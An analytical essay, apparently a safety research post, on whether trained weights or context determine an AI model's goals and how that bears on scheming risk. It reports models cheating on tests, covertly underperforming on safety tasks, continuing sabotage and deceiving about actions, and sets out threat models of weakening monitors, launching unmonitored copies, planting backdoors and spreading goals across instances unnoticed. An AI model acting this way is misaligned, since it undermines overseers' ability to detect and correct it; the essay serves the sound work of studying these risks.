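An agent can think hard about how to achieve its goals without ever questioning the goals themselves. An accountant, for example, may spend a career finding better ways to close the books without asking whether the company should exist. A commenter on Lucassen's post proposed training agents to be like this. Developers would insert mistakes into long tasks and train the agent to notice recent ones quickly, while treating the ability to question much earlier decisions as dangerous. The drawback is that the agent would sometimes work for a long time on a plan that was wrong from the start.

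This separation may not hold on very hard tasks. Agents question a subgoal when it proves a poor way to achieve a larger goal, so repeated failure leads them to question goals higher in the hierarchy. Herd adds that ordinary task training discourages goal changes only about as much as is needed to prevent them during training, and that deployment may create more pressure to reconsider.

Even if an agent questions a goal, it may be unable to give it up. One of Herd's commenters compares following instructions to thirst, which people can wish they didn't feel but can't stop feeling. Herd replies that hunger strikers have died for goals they adopted by reasoning. Both are right, because a striker still feels hungry, but the adopted goal better predicts what the striker does. The commenter's point is stronger for a frozen model, because reasoning can't change its weights. The trained tendencies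 in those weights influence every word of the reflection and remain after a reset, so a conclusion that conflicts with them has to overcome them again in each new context.

The same point supports the hope that a model's trained character will survive reflection. It is probably hard to persuade a kind and honest model that it should stop being kind and honest. Herd agrees that people usually keep their values as they grow up, but attributes this to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that models lack. Without them, a model might understand kindness perfectly and still decide that kindness isn't its real goal. His argument removes one reason to expect stability, but training may provide others.

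*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished debate between two writers, suggests which traits might survive reflection. Matt argues that a capable agent may never take extra computing power without permission, even if it knows how, because doing so isn't among its learned habits. His opponent replies that any original six-month research project includes many problems less familiar than finding spare computers, so an agent that can solve those would use the same methods to get computing power. The opponent imagines an agent that training has given one particular scientist's style of research. If the style is only a habit, the agent may notice after some months that it never has certain kinds of ideas, and work to correct this. If the style is one of its goals, the agent would probably keep it even if it hindered its other goals.

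If the opponent is right, reflection threatens good behaviour that is merely habitual, such as not using someone else's computers only because the idea never came up. But it would also threaten bad habits, such as flattery, in an agent that values honesty. An ordinary test can't easily show whether an agent's restraint is a habit or a goal, because the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

Reflection can also correct an unwanted aim directly. In the stock-trading experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to its rewritten instructions only when it could reason before acting. This is a modest example, because the model had to check whether its actions matched its instructions, which is easier than judging whether an aim is worth having. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI is committed to a norm only if it has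 a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the corresponding goal, which is roughly the ability to keep performing well with limited resources by changing itself appropriately. On that view, an agent without this capacity was never committed to honesty.

### What experiments have tested so far

There is little direct evidence on how reflection changes a model's goals. By September 2025, Herd had found no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its goals. The closest was a 2024 study in which Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models from the GPT-4 era moved sensibly from a subgoal back to the goal it served. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise found no work on whether AI systems can reflect in the way that second-order desires (desires about which desires to have) require. It left open whether reasoning in context could change an AI's goals or whether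 that would take further learning.

Herd also points to two patterns seen in use or in tests, though neither involved a model reasoning about its goals. The Nova persona announced a wish to survive after users had asked the model about itself. In March 2025 a moderator of the forum LessWrong reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by Nova or something similar. The drift into spiritual bliss occurred in idle conversation, but it also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which Anthropic had given the model a specific task or role. These cases suggest that the pattern can displace a task.

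Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals in a long session, which he ran only once so that he couldn't pick the most striking result. The model came up with many of his arguments on its own but needed a lot of prodding to go deeper. With little prompting, it suggested preventing its future self from changing its interpretation of its goals. That is mildly encouraging, since the suggestion was meant to protect the values the model already had. But many of Herd's questions restated his own concerns, and the model could only talk, so the session doesn't show that it would act on its suggestion.

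A more systematic experiment, *Illusions of reflection* (2025), tested how well models reflect on their own work. The more open-ended the task, the worse they performed both before and after reflection, and models marketed for reasoning had no advantage. The study concludes that their reflection lacked the active monitoring that helps people respect constraints. A model that can't reliably check its work against a stated constraint will probably be bad at finding conflicts among its own values. This would make reflection less dangerous, but also less useful for correcting unwanted aims. The tested models are at least a year old, and newer ones may reflect better.

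Herd proposes using scripted prompts or a second model to make a model reason about its goals, and then measuring changes in what it says and does. In comparison runs, the model should reason at the same length about something else, because long contexts can change behaviour by themselves. The model should also be tested on new tasks that don't mention the reflection, since what it says about its goals may not match what it does.

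## What the trained weights determine

A frozen model returns to its trained tendencies in every new context, which suggests that training hardly changes which goals a context can induce but strongly changes which of them last. If so, developers waste effort when they try to make unwanted goals unreachable, and should instead train models to abandon such goals quickly.

For a goal $g$ and a model with weights $\theta$, let $K_\theta(g)$ be the length of the shortest input that makes the model act on $g$ in at least half of its runs. Let $L_\theta(g)$ be the average number of turns for which the model keeps acting on $g$ after that input is gone. This is $1/q$ in the two-state chain. On this view, further training leaves $K$ roughly the same but changes $L$ by a large factor.

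### The best case for the view

Wolf and colleagues' theorem supports the part about $K$, since making a behaviour much rarer adds only a few sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it. Experiments support the part about $L$. Models end up in visibly different states when nobody steers them, and they differ in whether they correct a bad start. In UK AISI's tests, the four Claude models never began sabotage unprompted, but they continued it in 0% to 7% of transcripts, depending on the model.

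However, part of this contrast may come from the tests. Suppose that the odds of a model acting on a goal in the next turn are $A$ if it wasn't already doing so, and $AH$ if it was. $A$ reflects how well the goal fits the model's trained tendencies, and $H$ how strongly its own recent behaviour pulls it along. Then

$$p = \frac{A}{1+A}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+AH},$$

and the average stay is $1+AH$ turns. Since $A$ appears in both rates, training that makes a goal less appealing in general makes it rarer and also shorter-lived.

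| Effect of training | Entry rate per turn | Average stay | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($A$ = 1/1,000, $H$ = 100,000) | 0.1% | 101 turns | 9.2% |
| $A$ ten times smaller | 0.01% | 11 turns | 0.1% |
| $H$ a hundred times smaller | 0.1% | 2 turns | 0.2% |
| $A$ ten times smaller, $H$ ten times larger | 0.01% | 101 turns | 1.0% |

A team might compare the untrained model with the one whose $A$ is ten times smaller, giving each 300 one-turn tests and 20 continuation tests of 30 turns. In the one-turn tests, it will most likely see no entries from either model, since the chance of seeing none is 74% for the untrained model and 97% for the other. But about 15 of the untrained model's 20 continuation runs will still be in the goal state at the end, compared with about one of the other model's. The team would conclude that training had changed persistence but not the entry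 rate, although it had cut both roughly tenfold. UK AISI's results for the Claude models follow the same pattern, so they can't show that the models' entry rates are alike.

### How the view fares under each meaning of "reachable"

If any input is allowed, the view is nearly true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models because it is true of almost all of them. Allowing any input also means that a prompt of a million sentences counts the same as a prompt of three.

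Training can greatly reduce what an attacker with a fixed budget can get a model to do. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on open reasoning models before and after two kinds of safety training. One attack, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that gets a harmful request answered. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it succeeded on about 70% of requests before the training, 29% after ordinary safety training, and 12% after a version that also taught the model to recover from bad reasoning. All three rates are above zero, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

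The gaps are even wider between models from different companies. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, whose tests include instructions planted in a prompt to change a model's behaviour. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The two models also differ in size and design, so training may not explain the whole gap.

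Training also changes how models behave on ordinary inputs, sometimes for the worse. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by the company Goodfire in which researchers gave small models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Training rewarded correct answers however the models got them, and the models learned to open the file almost every time, even though the instruction not to was still in the context.

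A less extreme case appeared in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap. An OpenAI researcher saw no evidence of strategy and suggested that the model finds the safety tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse outright. The gap may therefore not reflect a goal state, but it is a tendency that Astra has and its predecessor lacked, and it appears without a special prompt.

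So under a budget or in ordinary use, the contrast between entry and persistence is at most a matter of degree.

### Goals a model can't take up

Training also limits which goals any prompt can induce, because a model can't pursue a goal that it can't represent or lacks the skill to act on.

The weights set a fairly soft limit on which goals a model can represent, because a context can explain a great deal. A booking agent with no prior knowledge of the fourth floor can learn all it needs from one email. But some goals require concepts that a model would struggle to learn from a prompt. A model can hardly aim for high scores from the program that graded it in training unless it has some idea that such programs exist. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on how models reason about training, points out that today's models already know about reward models and alignment tests from pretraining.

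Skill is a harder limit. Suppose that keeping the meeting room empty without anyone noticing takes 20 steps, and a single mistake exposes the agent. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. Training that made the agent more careful but left its aims unchanged would therefore bring the goal within practical reach. Because training for skill adds goals to the reachable set in this way, the view that training hardly changes which goals can be induced is wrong even before safety training is considered.

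This also makes persistence harder to measure. An agent that loses track of its own excuses after six turns looks as if it has given up the goal. If a later version lasts 60 turns, it may be just as attached to the goal as the earlier one but better at remembering its excuses. A simple check is to tell both versions openly to pursue the goal and count how many turns each can keep doing so.

### Trained characters and prompted ones

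The cleanest evidence on training comes from experiments that hold the input fixed and vary only the method used to produce the model's behavior. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared training, prompt instructions and activation steering as ways to give a model a persona. The comparison used three open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 11 personas, including a poet, a flatterer and a saboteur that hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner.

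The training starts from about ten handwritten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's claim to enjoy gentle teasing. A larger model reads the statements and answers a set of questions in character. The smaller model then learns to prefer those answers to its own. Next, it writes about itself and talks with itself as the persona, and the researchers train it on 12,000 of these texts.

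To test how deep each persona went, the researchers asked 500 new questions, each with one of eight instructions telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then tested whether a separate classifier could identify the persona from the answer. Prompted personas often gave way to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average. All of the methods could produce a persona, so they differed mainly in how well it survived these instructions.

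The test is somewhat unfair to prompting, though. A model prompted to be sarcastic is playing a role, so when a user asks it to stop, stopping is the obedient response. The trained model is sarcastic by default, so "your real self" refers to the sarcastic persona. The result shows which persona is a model's default more than how strongly a persona resists being dropped.

Another of their tests avoids this problem. The original model answered the opening question as an ordinary assistant, the user said "Tell me more," and a trained version wrote the next reply. It had no instruction to keep or drop a persona, but the earlier reply in its context was in the wrong character. The researchers scored how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in the new reply, with 1 as a perfect score.

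| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the larger model's answers | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus the model's texts about itself | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The first kind of training made the models more likely to continue in the voice already in the context. Adding the texts about the models themselves made them return more reliably to the trained character after a turn that wasn't their own. In the two-state chain, this addition raised the exit rate from the ordinary assistant's state. The evidence covers only one further turn, and a classifier that recognises sarcasm measures style more than goals.

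Training can also make different models alike. The researchers had each model choose between pairs of traits many times, then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training, and at 0.87 after training on the same gentle, caring persona. At least for manner, then, where a model settles depends more on its later training than on the model it started as.

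The same method can make an unwanted persona easy to enter. The saboteur version of Llama fell from 45.9% to 34.1% on a standard test of truthfulness, and from 67.4% to 53.9% on a broad test of knowledge. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the persona may have caused these drops, since its statements encourage subtly misleading answers. If so, the model adopted the persona even on plain quiz questions that did not call for deception. *Conditional misalignment* found a narrower effect, in which the bad behaviour appeared only in response to cues from the harmful training. In both cases, training reduced the amount of input needed to bring out the trained character.

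### Training a model to recover

Ordinary safety training may do the opposite of what the view predicts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that much of the difference between models with and without safety training lay in the first few words of their answers. When both kinds of model had to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot", those without safety training became much safer and the gap shrank considerably.

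The paper also explains why this would happen. People who write example answers for training don't naturally write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. When a model learns from rewards on its own answers, it soon refuses from the first word, so it almost never produces a bad start from which it could learn to recover. Such training therefore lowers the entry rate but does little to raise the exit rate.

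Peng and colleagues gave a model practice in recovering from flawed reasoning, using a reinforcement learning method called RECAP. For about half of the harmful requests, they began the model's reasoning with several hundred words of unsafe reasoning from another model. For some harmless requests, they began it with reasoning that leaned towards a needless refusal. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to notice the problem and correct it. They trained a comparison model on the same requests with the same kind of reinforcement learning, but without the flawed starts.

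These are the shares of unsafe answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, calculated from their safety scores:

| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 31.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The same requests after flawed reasoning | 50.8% | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 65.6% | 22.4% | 8.4% |
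| Disguised requests (Fortress) | 42.1% | 32.2% | 19.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning cut unsafe answers to plain requests by a factor of about 30, but only by a factor of 2.6 when the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. It mostly made the reasoning less likely to go wrong in the first place. Recovery training cut unsafe answers after a bad start by another factor of ten but didn't change the rate on plain requests, so tests using only plain requests would not have distinguished the two models.

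Results on the disguised requests also improved, although by smaller factors. None of these requests included flawed reasoning, so the improvement looks like a lower entry rate within a budget. But the tests count only final answers, so a model that starts reasoning towards a harmful answer and then stops counts as safe. Some of the apparent drop in entry could be faster exit within a single reply. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the models with recovery training revised their reasoning midway more often. Whether a test measures $p$ or $q$ can therefore depend on how finely it divides the model's work.

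The two rates can also conflict. When every harmful request in training came with a flawed start to the reasoning, the model was less safe than when only some did, because it didn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. Supplying a good start was worse than supplying none, since the model could earn its reward by following that start and never had to correct anything.

Models still usually recovered when the researchers interfered repeatedly. The researchers let a model finish its reasoning, told it to disregard everything so far, and inserted the flawed start again. After three rounds, the share of safe answers had fallen from 79% to 70% with ordinary training, and from 98.7% to 97.4% with recovery training. These results concern single answers to harmful requests, so they don't show that a model would give up a goal it had pursued for 40 turns with tools and files.

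Models that behave the same way can also differ internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used each of three methods to train three models to refuse harmful requests. The method affected how the network computed its refusals, and training on written justifications gave a distinct pattern in all three models. No method produced refusals that were both spread over many components and correctable with small edits while also leaving general ability intact. So two models that refuse equally often may still fail under different kinds of pressure.

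These experiments suggest a narrower claim than the original view. Training changes the rate at which a model enters a goal state or the rate at which it stays in one, depending on which the model practices. Because most training starts from a clean context, models have had less practice staying in goal states than entering them.

### Score-seeking as a trained motive

Some motives appear in so many contexts that no particular prompt can be causing them. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat on tasks because this raises their score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming, in which a model can score well by doing something its designers didn't intend. Every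 model tested exploited most of the settings at more than negligible rates, Grok 4 the most and Claude models the least.

Later tests of newer models rank the developers similarly. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Grok cheated 78% of the time, Gemini 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 11%. In Gray Swan's tests, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the tasks differ from test to test, the similar ranking probably comes from the models and how their developers trained them.

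A high rate of cheating doesn't by itself reveal a model's motive. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do the task as intended act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two motives by training a model on invented documents, which state that the grader likes one thing and another authority, such as the user or the law, likes something else, and then testing whose preferences the model follows. The researchers repeated this with copies of the model saved at several points in one run of reinforcement learning. The grader's influence grew over the run, while that of the other authorities stayed about flat. Since each copy learned the same beliefs, the growth must come from the reinforcement learning done before the copies were saved.

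Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is still a reason not to treat score-seeking as automatic. The effect probably depends on details of the training run, such as which tasks it contained and how easily a model could cheat on them.

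People also disagree about what the weights have learned. *Demand characteristics* argues that a model infers from the context what somebody is testing, much as volunteers in a psychology experiment guess its purpose and adjust. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this habit because it earns reward, without giving the model a drive towards reward itself. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that phrases such as "solve this task" sound like school, where somebody always marks the work. On these accounts, training makes the model inclined to look for how its work will be judged, and the context determines what it aims for.

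The explanations predict different results when a task is rewritten so that nothing in it resembles an exam. If the context supplies the aim, most of the cheating should disappear. If the motive is in the weights, it should persist, provided that the model can still work out what would score well. The existing evidence is mixed. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating, which suggests that context has a large influence. But Goodfire's models opened the answer file despite an explicit instruction not to. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model undergoing reinforcement learning for capabilities increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions when the two conflicted.

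Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect a single broad motive, which is that a way of thinking that helps in every task gets reinforced more often than a habit that helps only with spreadsheets. But current models don't fit this pattern neatly, and Redwood Research calls their misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

If score-seeking is a trained motive, it can end with each task and return with the next, because almost any task with a measurable result is enough to trigger it. Measuring how long it lasts would therefore miss most of the problem, and deleting notes or resetting the context would not remove it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes that developers accept such a motive and choose its form. They would deliberately train a drive to score well by whatever criteria the user states,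 so that reinforcement learning strengthens that drive instead of a worse one. A user could then direct the drive by describing the criteria.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

No published study measures both how easily a frozen model takes up a goal and how soon it drops it, for the same goals and at several stages of one model's training. Existing studies cover most of what this would require. Højmark and colleagues compared several checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), and Peng and colleagues tracked their models' answers with and without a flawed start during training.

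A fuller version could use an open model such as Olmo 3, with perhaps six checkpoints running from plain text prediction to the end of reinforcement learning. The researchers would also train two branches from one of these checkpoints on the same tasks, one with practice in recovery and one without. They would pick a dozen goals that are easy to recognise in an agent's actions, such as steering purchases to one supplier or keeping a certain room empty. They would need to confirm that every checkpoint can pursue each goal when openly told to, because otherwise differences in skill would look like differences in aims.

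To measure entry, the researchers would give each checkpoint inputs that favour the goal, with several kinds of wording and lengths of one, two, four, eight exchanges and so on. Then they would set a new task that doesn't mention the goal but offers a chance to act on it. The length at which the model acts on the goal in half the runs is an estimate of $K$, but only an upper limit, because another input might work in fewer exchanges. Repeating the test with a sample of ordinary work messages would show how often the model enters the goal state in everyday use.

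To measure persistence, the researchers would give each checkpoint as much input as it needs to act on the goal in, say, nine runs out of ten. If every checkpoint received the same input, some would barely enter the goal state, and their quick return to normal would be little evidence about the exit rate. The researchers would then delete the input, leave the agent's own actions in the context, and count the turns of ordinary work until the agent stops acting on the goal. A resistant checkpoint would need a longer input and might leave a longer record of its own actions, so they should repeat the test with one transcript shared by all checkpoints. The result would be much more convincing if the two versions agreed. They would also run fresh instances on the same work without the goal to see how often it arises by itself.

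The experiment is a manageable size. Six checkpoints and a dozen goals, with 100 runs for each goal at each checkpoint, make 7,200 runs, or 14,400 with both kinds of starting context, plus the two branches. With 100 runs, the exit rate has a statistical error of roughly 10%, which is small enough to distinguish an average stay of 10 turns from one of 15. Runs still in the goal state at the end would have to count as unfinished, not as exits.

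The original view predicts that $K$ stays nearly level across the checkpoints while $L$ changes severalfold. If training mostly changes how appealing a goal is in general, $K$ should rise as $L$ falls for each goal, and a developer could estimate one from the other. If training mainly changes what the model practises, the two branches should need similar inputs to take up a goal but differ in how soon they drop it. The dozen goals should include score-seeking, because it might be the one goal whose $K$ falls towards zero as reinforcement learning continues.

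## Which property matters more for scheming risk

If training can change how easily a goal arises (reachability) without changing how long it lasts (stability), or the reverse, developers need to know which to work on. The answer depends on how long the scheming plan is, how many instances can contribute to it, and whether people can undo the damage. Scheming seems to depend on stability because it involves a plan that extends beyond the present task. Reachability may matter more when a plan needs only one session to do one thing, since the same frozen model may run in a million sessions a day.

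### A covert plan needs an aim that lasts

Suppose an agent inside an AI company wants to weaken the software that monitors it. It has to learn how the software works, write a change that passes review, give the reviewer a false reason for it and keep the real reason out of its notes. If the agent loses the aim halfway, it will probably abandon the change and may even point out the flaw. The chance of keeping the aim for 20 more turns is about one in a million if the exit rate $q$ is 0.5, and 90% if it is 0.005.

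Longer plans also have to carry over from one instance to the next. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which one consistent unwanted agent influences most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, in which an unwanted goal appears only on certain inputs. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more severe, partly because small acts in one session can prepare for a larger one in another. Instances could coordinate this way on a goal that appears only in rare contexts only if the instance holding it controlled much of what later instances read, or if the same trigger appeared reliably in many similar contexts.

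The agent also has to hide its aim for as long as it holds it. Anthropic gave several recent Claude models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another model try to extract it over long conversations. None of the models reliably kept the password secret. This is mildly reassuring, but a scheming agent would rarely face such persistent questioning in deployment.

### One harmful act needs no lasting aim

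An agent can falsify an experiment or leak a key in a single turn. If a model runs a million sessions a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an act, one will happen per day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. An evaluator who ran 10,000 similar sessions before release would have had a 1% chance of seeing one.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes took excessive measures to get round an obstacle in its task. In fewer than two in a million completions (single outputs of the model), it was also dishonest about such measures or made them harder to notice. A widely used model produces millions of completions, so behavior this rare can still occur. Anthropic found no evidence of a hidden goal behind the cases it saw, so they are better examples of brief, rare states than of scheming.

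A single act doesn't amount to scheming, but its effects can last much longer than the goal that caused it, so even an unstable goal can have lasting results. A backdoor stays in the code after the instance that wrote it has stopped. An instance might also launch an unmonitored copy of itself, or change instructions that thousands of later instances read.

A shared trigger can have a similar effect. If a product's instructions contain a passage like the one from the Comet browser that made Gemini scheme more often, many instances may enter the same goal state without passing anything to each other, and their actions can add up.

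### Plan length, number of instances and reversibility

Suppose a model runs $N$ sessions a day, a session enters the goal state with probability $e$, and the plan then needs $n$ further turns. The expected number of completed plans per day is

$$C = N e\,(1-q)^n .$$

The table compares the average time between completed plans for a brief goal that arises often and a lasting goal that arises a hundred times less often.

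| Further turns needed | Brief goal (one entry a day, $q$ = 0.5) | Lasting goal (one entry per 100 days, $q$ = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 100 days |
| 5 | 32 days | 103 days |
| 10 | 2.8 years | 105 days |
| 20 | about 2,900 years | 111 days |
| 200 | practically never | 273 days |

The brief goal is more dangerous than the lasting one for plans of up to six further turns, and less dangerous for longer plans. Persistence matters little when a plan is much shorter than the average stay of $1/q$ turns, but it soon matters most as plans get longer. Halving an exit rate of 0.05 makes a 200-turn plan about 180 times as likely to succeed, while doubling the entry rate only doubles the number of completed plans.

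Running many instances can compensate for a goal that seldom passes from one instance to the next. Suppose a plan must survive three handovers through stored notes, and each instance that reads a note has a 7% chance of adopting the goal, the rate at which Mythos Preview continued sabotage in UK AISI's transcripts. If one instance reads each note, the plan survives about once in 2,900 attempts. If 50 instances read each note and any one of them can continue the plan, it survives 92% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate for notes, so these figures only illustrate the effect of scale. Instances can also shorten a plan by dividing it among themselves, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did in the joint projects METR describes.

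How long each harmful change lasts depends on whether people can reverse it. If the goal causes one harmful change a day and people undo each change after a week, about seven are in place at any time. If nobody can undo them, 365 are in place after a year. Where one irreversible act would be a catastrophe, the risk depends on how soon the first one happens, not on whether the instance still holds the goal afterwards.

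Anthropic lists six ways a misaligned model inside the company could create the conditions for later harm, and describes roughly what each would require. The last column is an inference from those requirements.

| Pathway | What the model would have to do | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor safety research | Simple acts, but very often | Frequent entry |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | A few well-chosen acts | Entry at the right moment |
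| Backdoors in code for later models | Careful strategy, many attempts, or both | Persistence or frequent entry |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Produce more data than one session can | Persistence across sessions |
| Copying the weights to an outside server | A few conspicuous acts, then a long and complex operation | Entry, then persistence |
| Launching an unmonitored copy inside the company | One successful launch, then sustained covert work | Entry, then persistence |

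Stability matters more for scheming in the strict sense, which usually involves a long plan. But the most worrying plans begin with a short step, such as launching an unmonitored copy, and for that step the model only needs to be in the goal state at the right moment. Anthropic expects that people could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage if they caught it reasonably quickly. It is less confident about an unmonitored copy, since even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

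### Counting and simplicity arguments about training

Carlsmith's counting argument for expecting training to produce schemers is that many more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. A model that wants what training rewards must have one of a fairly narrow set of goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now will help it gain the power to pursue that goal later. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to give scheming substantial probability unless something about training makes it unlikely, though he doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely.

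Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns to sort images into ten classes and then sees 1,000 new ones. There are $10^{1000}$ ways to label the new images, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones, and only one is entirely right. The counting argument would imply near-random answers, yet trained networks routinely label most new images correctly. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything.

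Their objection refutes any argument that counts all goals as equally likely, but it is weaker against one that counts weight settings. Simple patterns probably correspond to far more settings than complicated ones, which would help to explain why networks generalise. But then the number of possible goals no longer matters much, and the dispute is about whether schemers are simple.

According to the simplicity argument, training may reach a schemer's goal more easily than the intended one. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very simple, whereas the intended goal may need many qualifications. This gives the schemer an advantage if training favours simple solutions. Carlsmith suspects that the advantage is small, because a large network has plenty of room to represent a slightly more complex goal. Unlike a model that simply wants to do the task, a schemer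 also has to spend effort working out how to behave in training.

### Whether the route through deployment avoids these arguments

An unwanted goal could first arise during deployment even if training did not select a schemer. Redwood Research argues that this could happen in less capable models than scheming from the start would require. A model that schemed from the start would have to go unnoticed through most of its training and testing, while auditors could not have found a goal that only appeared after deployment.

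The counting argument changes when goals arise during deployment. Training produces one model, so a company probably won't end up with a kind of model that training rarely produces. But the deployed model runs millions of times, so even a rare kind of goal may arise in some instance. Mallen argued in 2025 that long-term goals give an instance a reason to influence later ones. A goal that does this can become important without being typical. Belrose and Pope's objection still applies to how often such goals arise, because the weights and the assigned work make some goals, such as passing a test, far more likely than others.

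A goal's simplicity may even matter more in deployment than in training, because summaries can drop the details of a complex goal. For example, compaction could shorten "get more computing power for projects the safety team has approved" to "get more computing power." This is a plausible but untested guess, which researchers could check by passing goals of different complexity through repeated summaries. Scheming also takes extra effort in deployment, as it does in training, and an instance usually has to do that work in a context that people can read.

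Deployment also has its own selection effects. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* models the feedback loops in which an agent acts on the world and then reads the results. It finds that these loops can produce optimisation with harmful side effects even without a training signal, and calls this in-context reward hacking. For example, an agent that rewrites an advertisement every hour after seeing the number of clicks might drift towards false claims because they attract more clicks. But these loops favour whatever improves the measured result, which needn't be secrecy or a long-term plan. An argument that scheming arises during deployment therefore doesn't have to assume that training selects schemers, but it still has to explain why scheming in particular would arise and last.

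### The dispute over whether people would notice

Section 5.5.3 of Anthropic's April report considers a Claude Code instance that gets an unwanted goal from information it comes across. To spread the goal, the instance would have to push code, send internal messages or ask users to post something for it. These channels carry readable text, and employees or automated checks see much of it. Recent models also struggle to write in codes too complex for a checker to decipher. If a large piece of such information reached hundreds of instances within a few days, somebody would probably notice it. The first attempts would probably also be clumsy, so the goal would fail to spread far or would cause obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic applies this argument to attacks that take days and to damage that people can repair.

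How much protection this gives depends on how many instances the plan needs. Suppose each instance that takes up the goal has an independent 1% chance of drawing somebody's attention. Then there is about a 5% chance that 300 instances all escape notice, and an 82% chance that 20 do. The argument is therefore strong against a plan that needs hundreds of instances but weak against one that needs 20. A note that reads like ordinary advice would lower the 1% chance for every instance.

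Anthropic has a separate reason to expect more than one chance to catch a misaligned model. If a model attacks with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is

$$np(1-p)^{n-1},$$

which is at most about 37% when $n$ is large. The model will therefore more likely than not attack either never or at least twice. The calculation is right, but the word "never" is important. At the value of $p$ that makes a single attack most likely, an attack that does happen is the only one 58% of the time. At a tenth of that value, it is the only one 95% of the time. So repetition gives little protection against very rare goals, unless the goal lasts and the same instance tries again. A lasting goal can complete longer plans, but it also gives people more evidence.

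A schemer might deliberately try to attack at a low rate. In Anthropic's tests, some models could keep to a chosen low rate when the prompt gave them an obvious source of randomness, but in more realistic settings they stopped acting almost entirely.

In a May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen calls spread during deployment the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model works against its developer across many contexts. He thinks this is "still quite unlikely right now" because current models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Mallen agrees with most of Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview. His main disagreement is about how long that analysis will hold, since it relies on weaknesses that he expects to disappear soon.

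A more capable instance could launch an unmonitored copy of itself and then alter other instances' instructions, memory files or servers, without having to use messages that employees read. Mallen also considers a more speculative mechanism based on subliminal learning. As Qureshi explains in notes to a podcast, researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it write apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, and the effect was strongest when both had the same base model. All instances of a frozen model share their weights, so something similar might conceivably happen through context alone. But Mallen expects that serious misbehaviour spread this way by current models would be noticeable.

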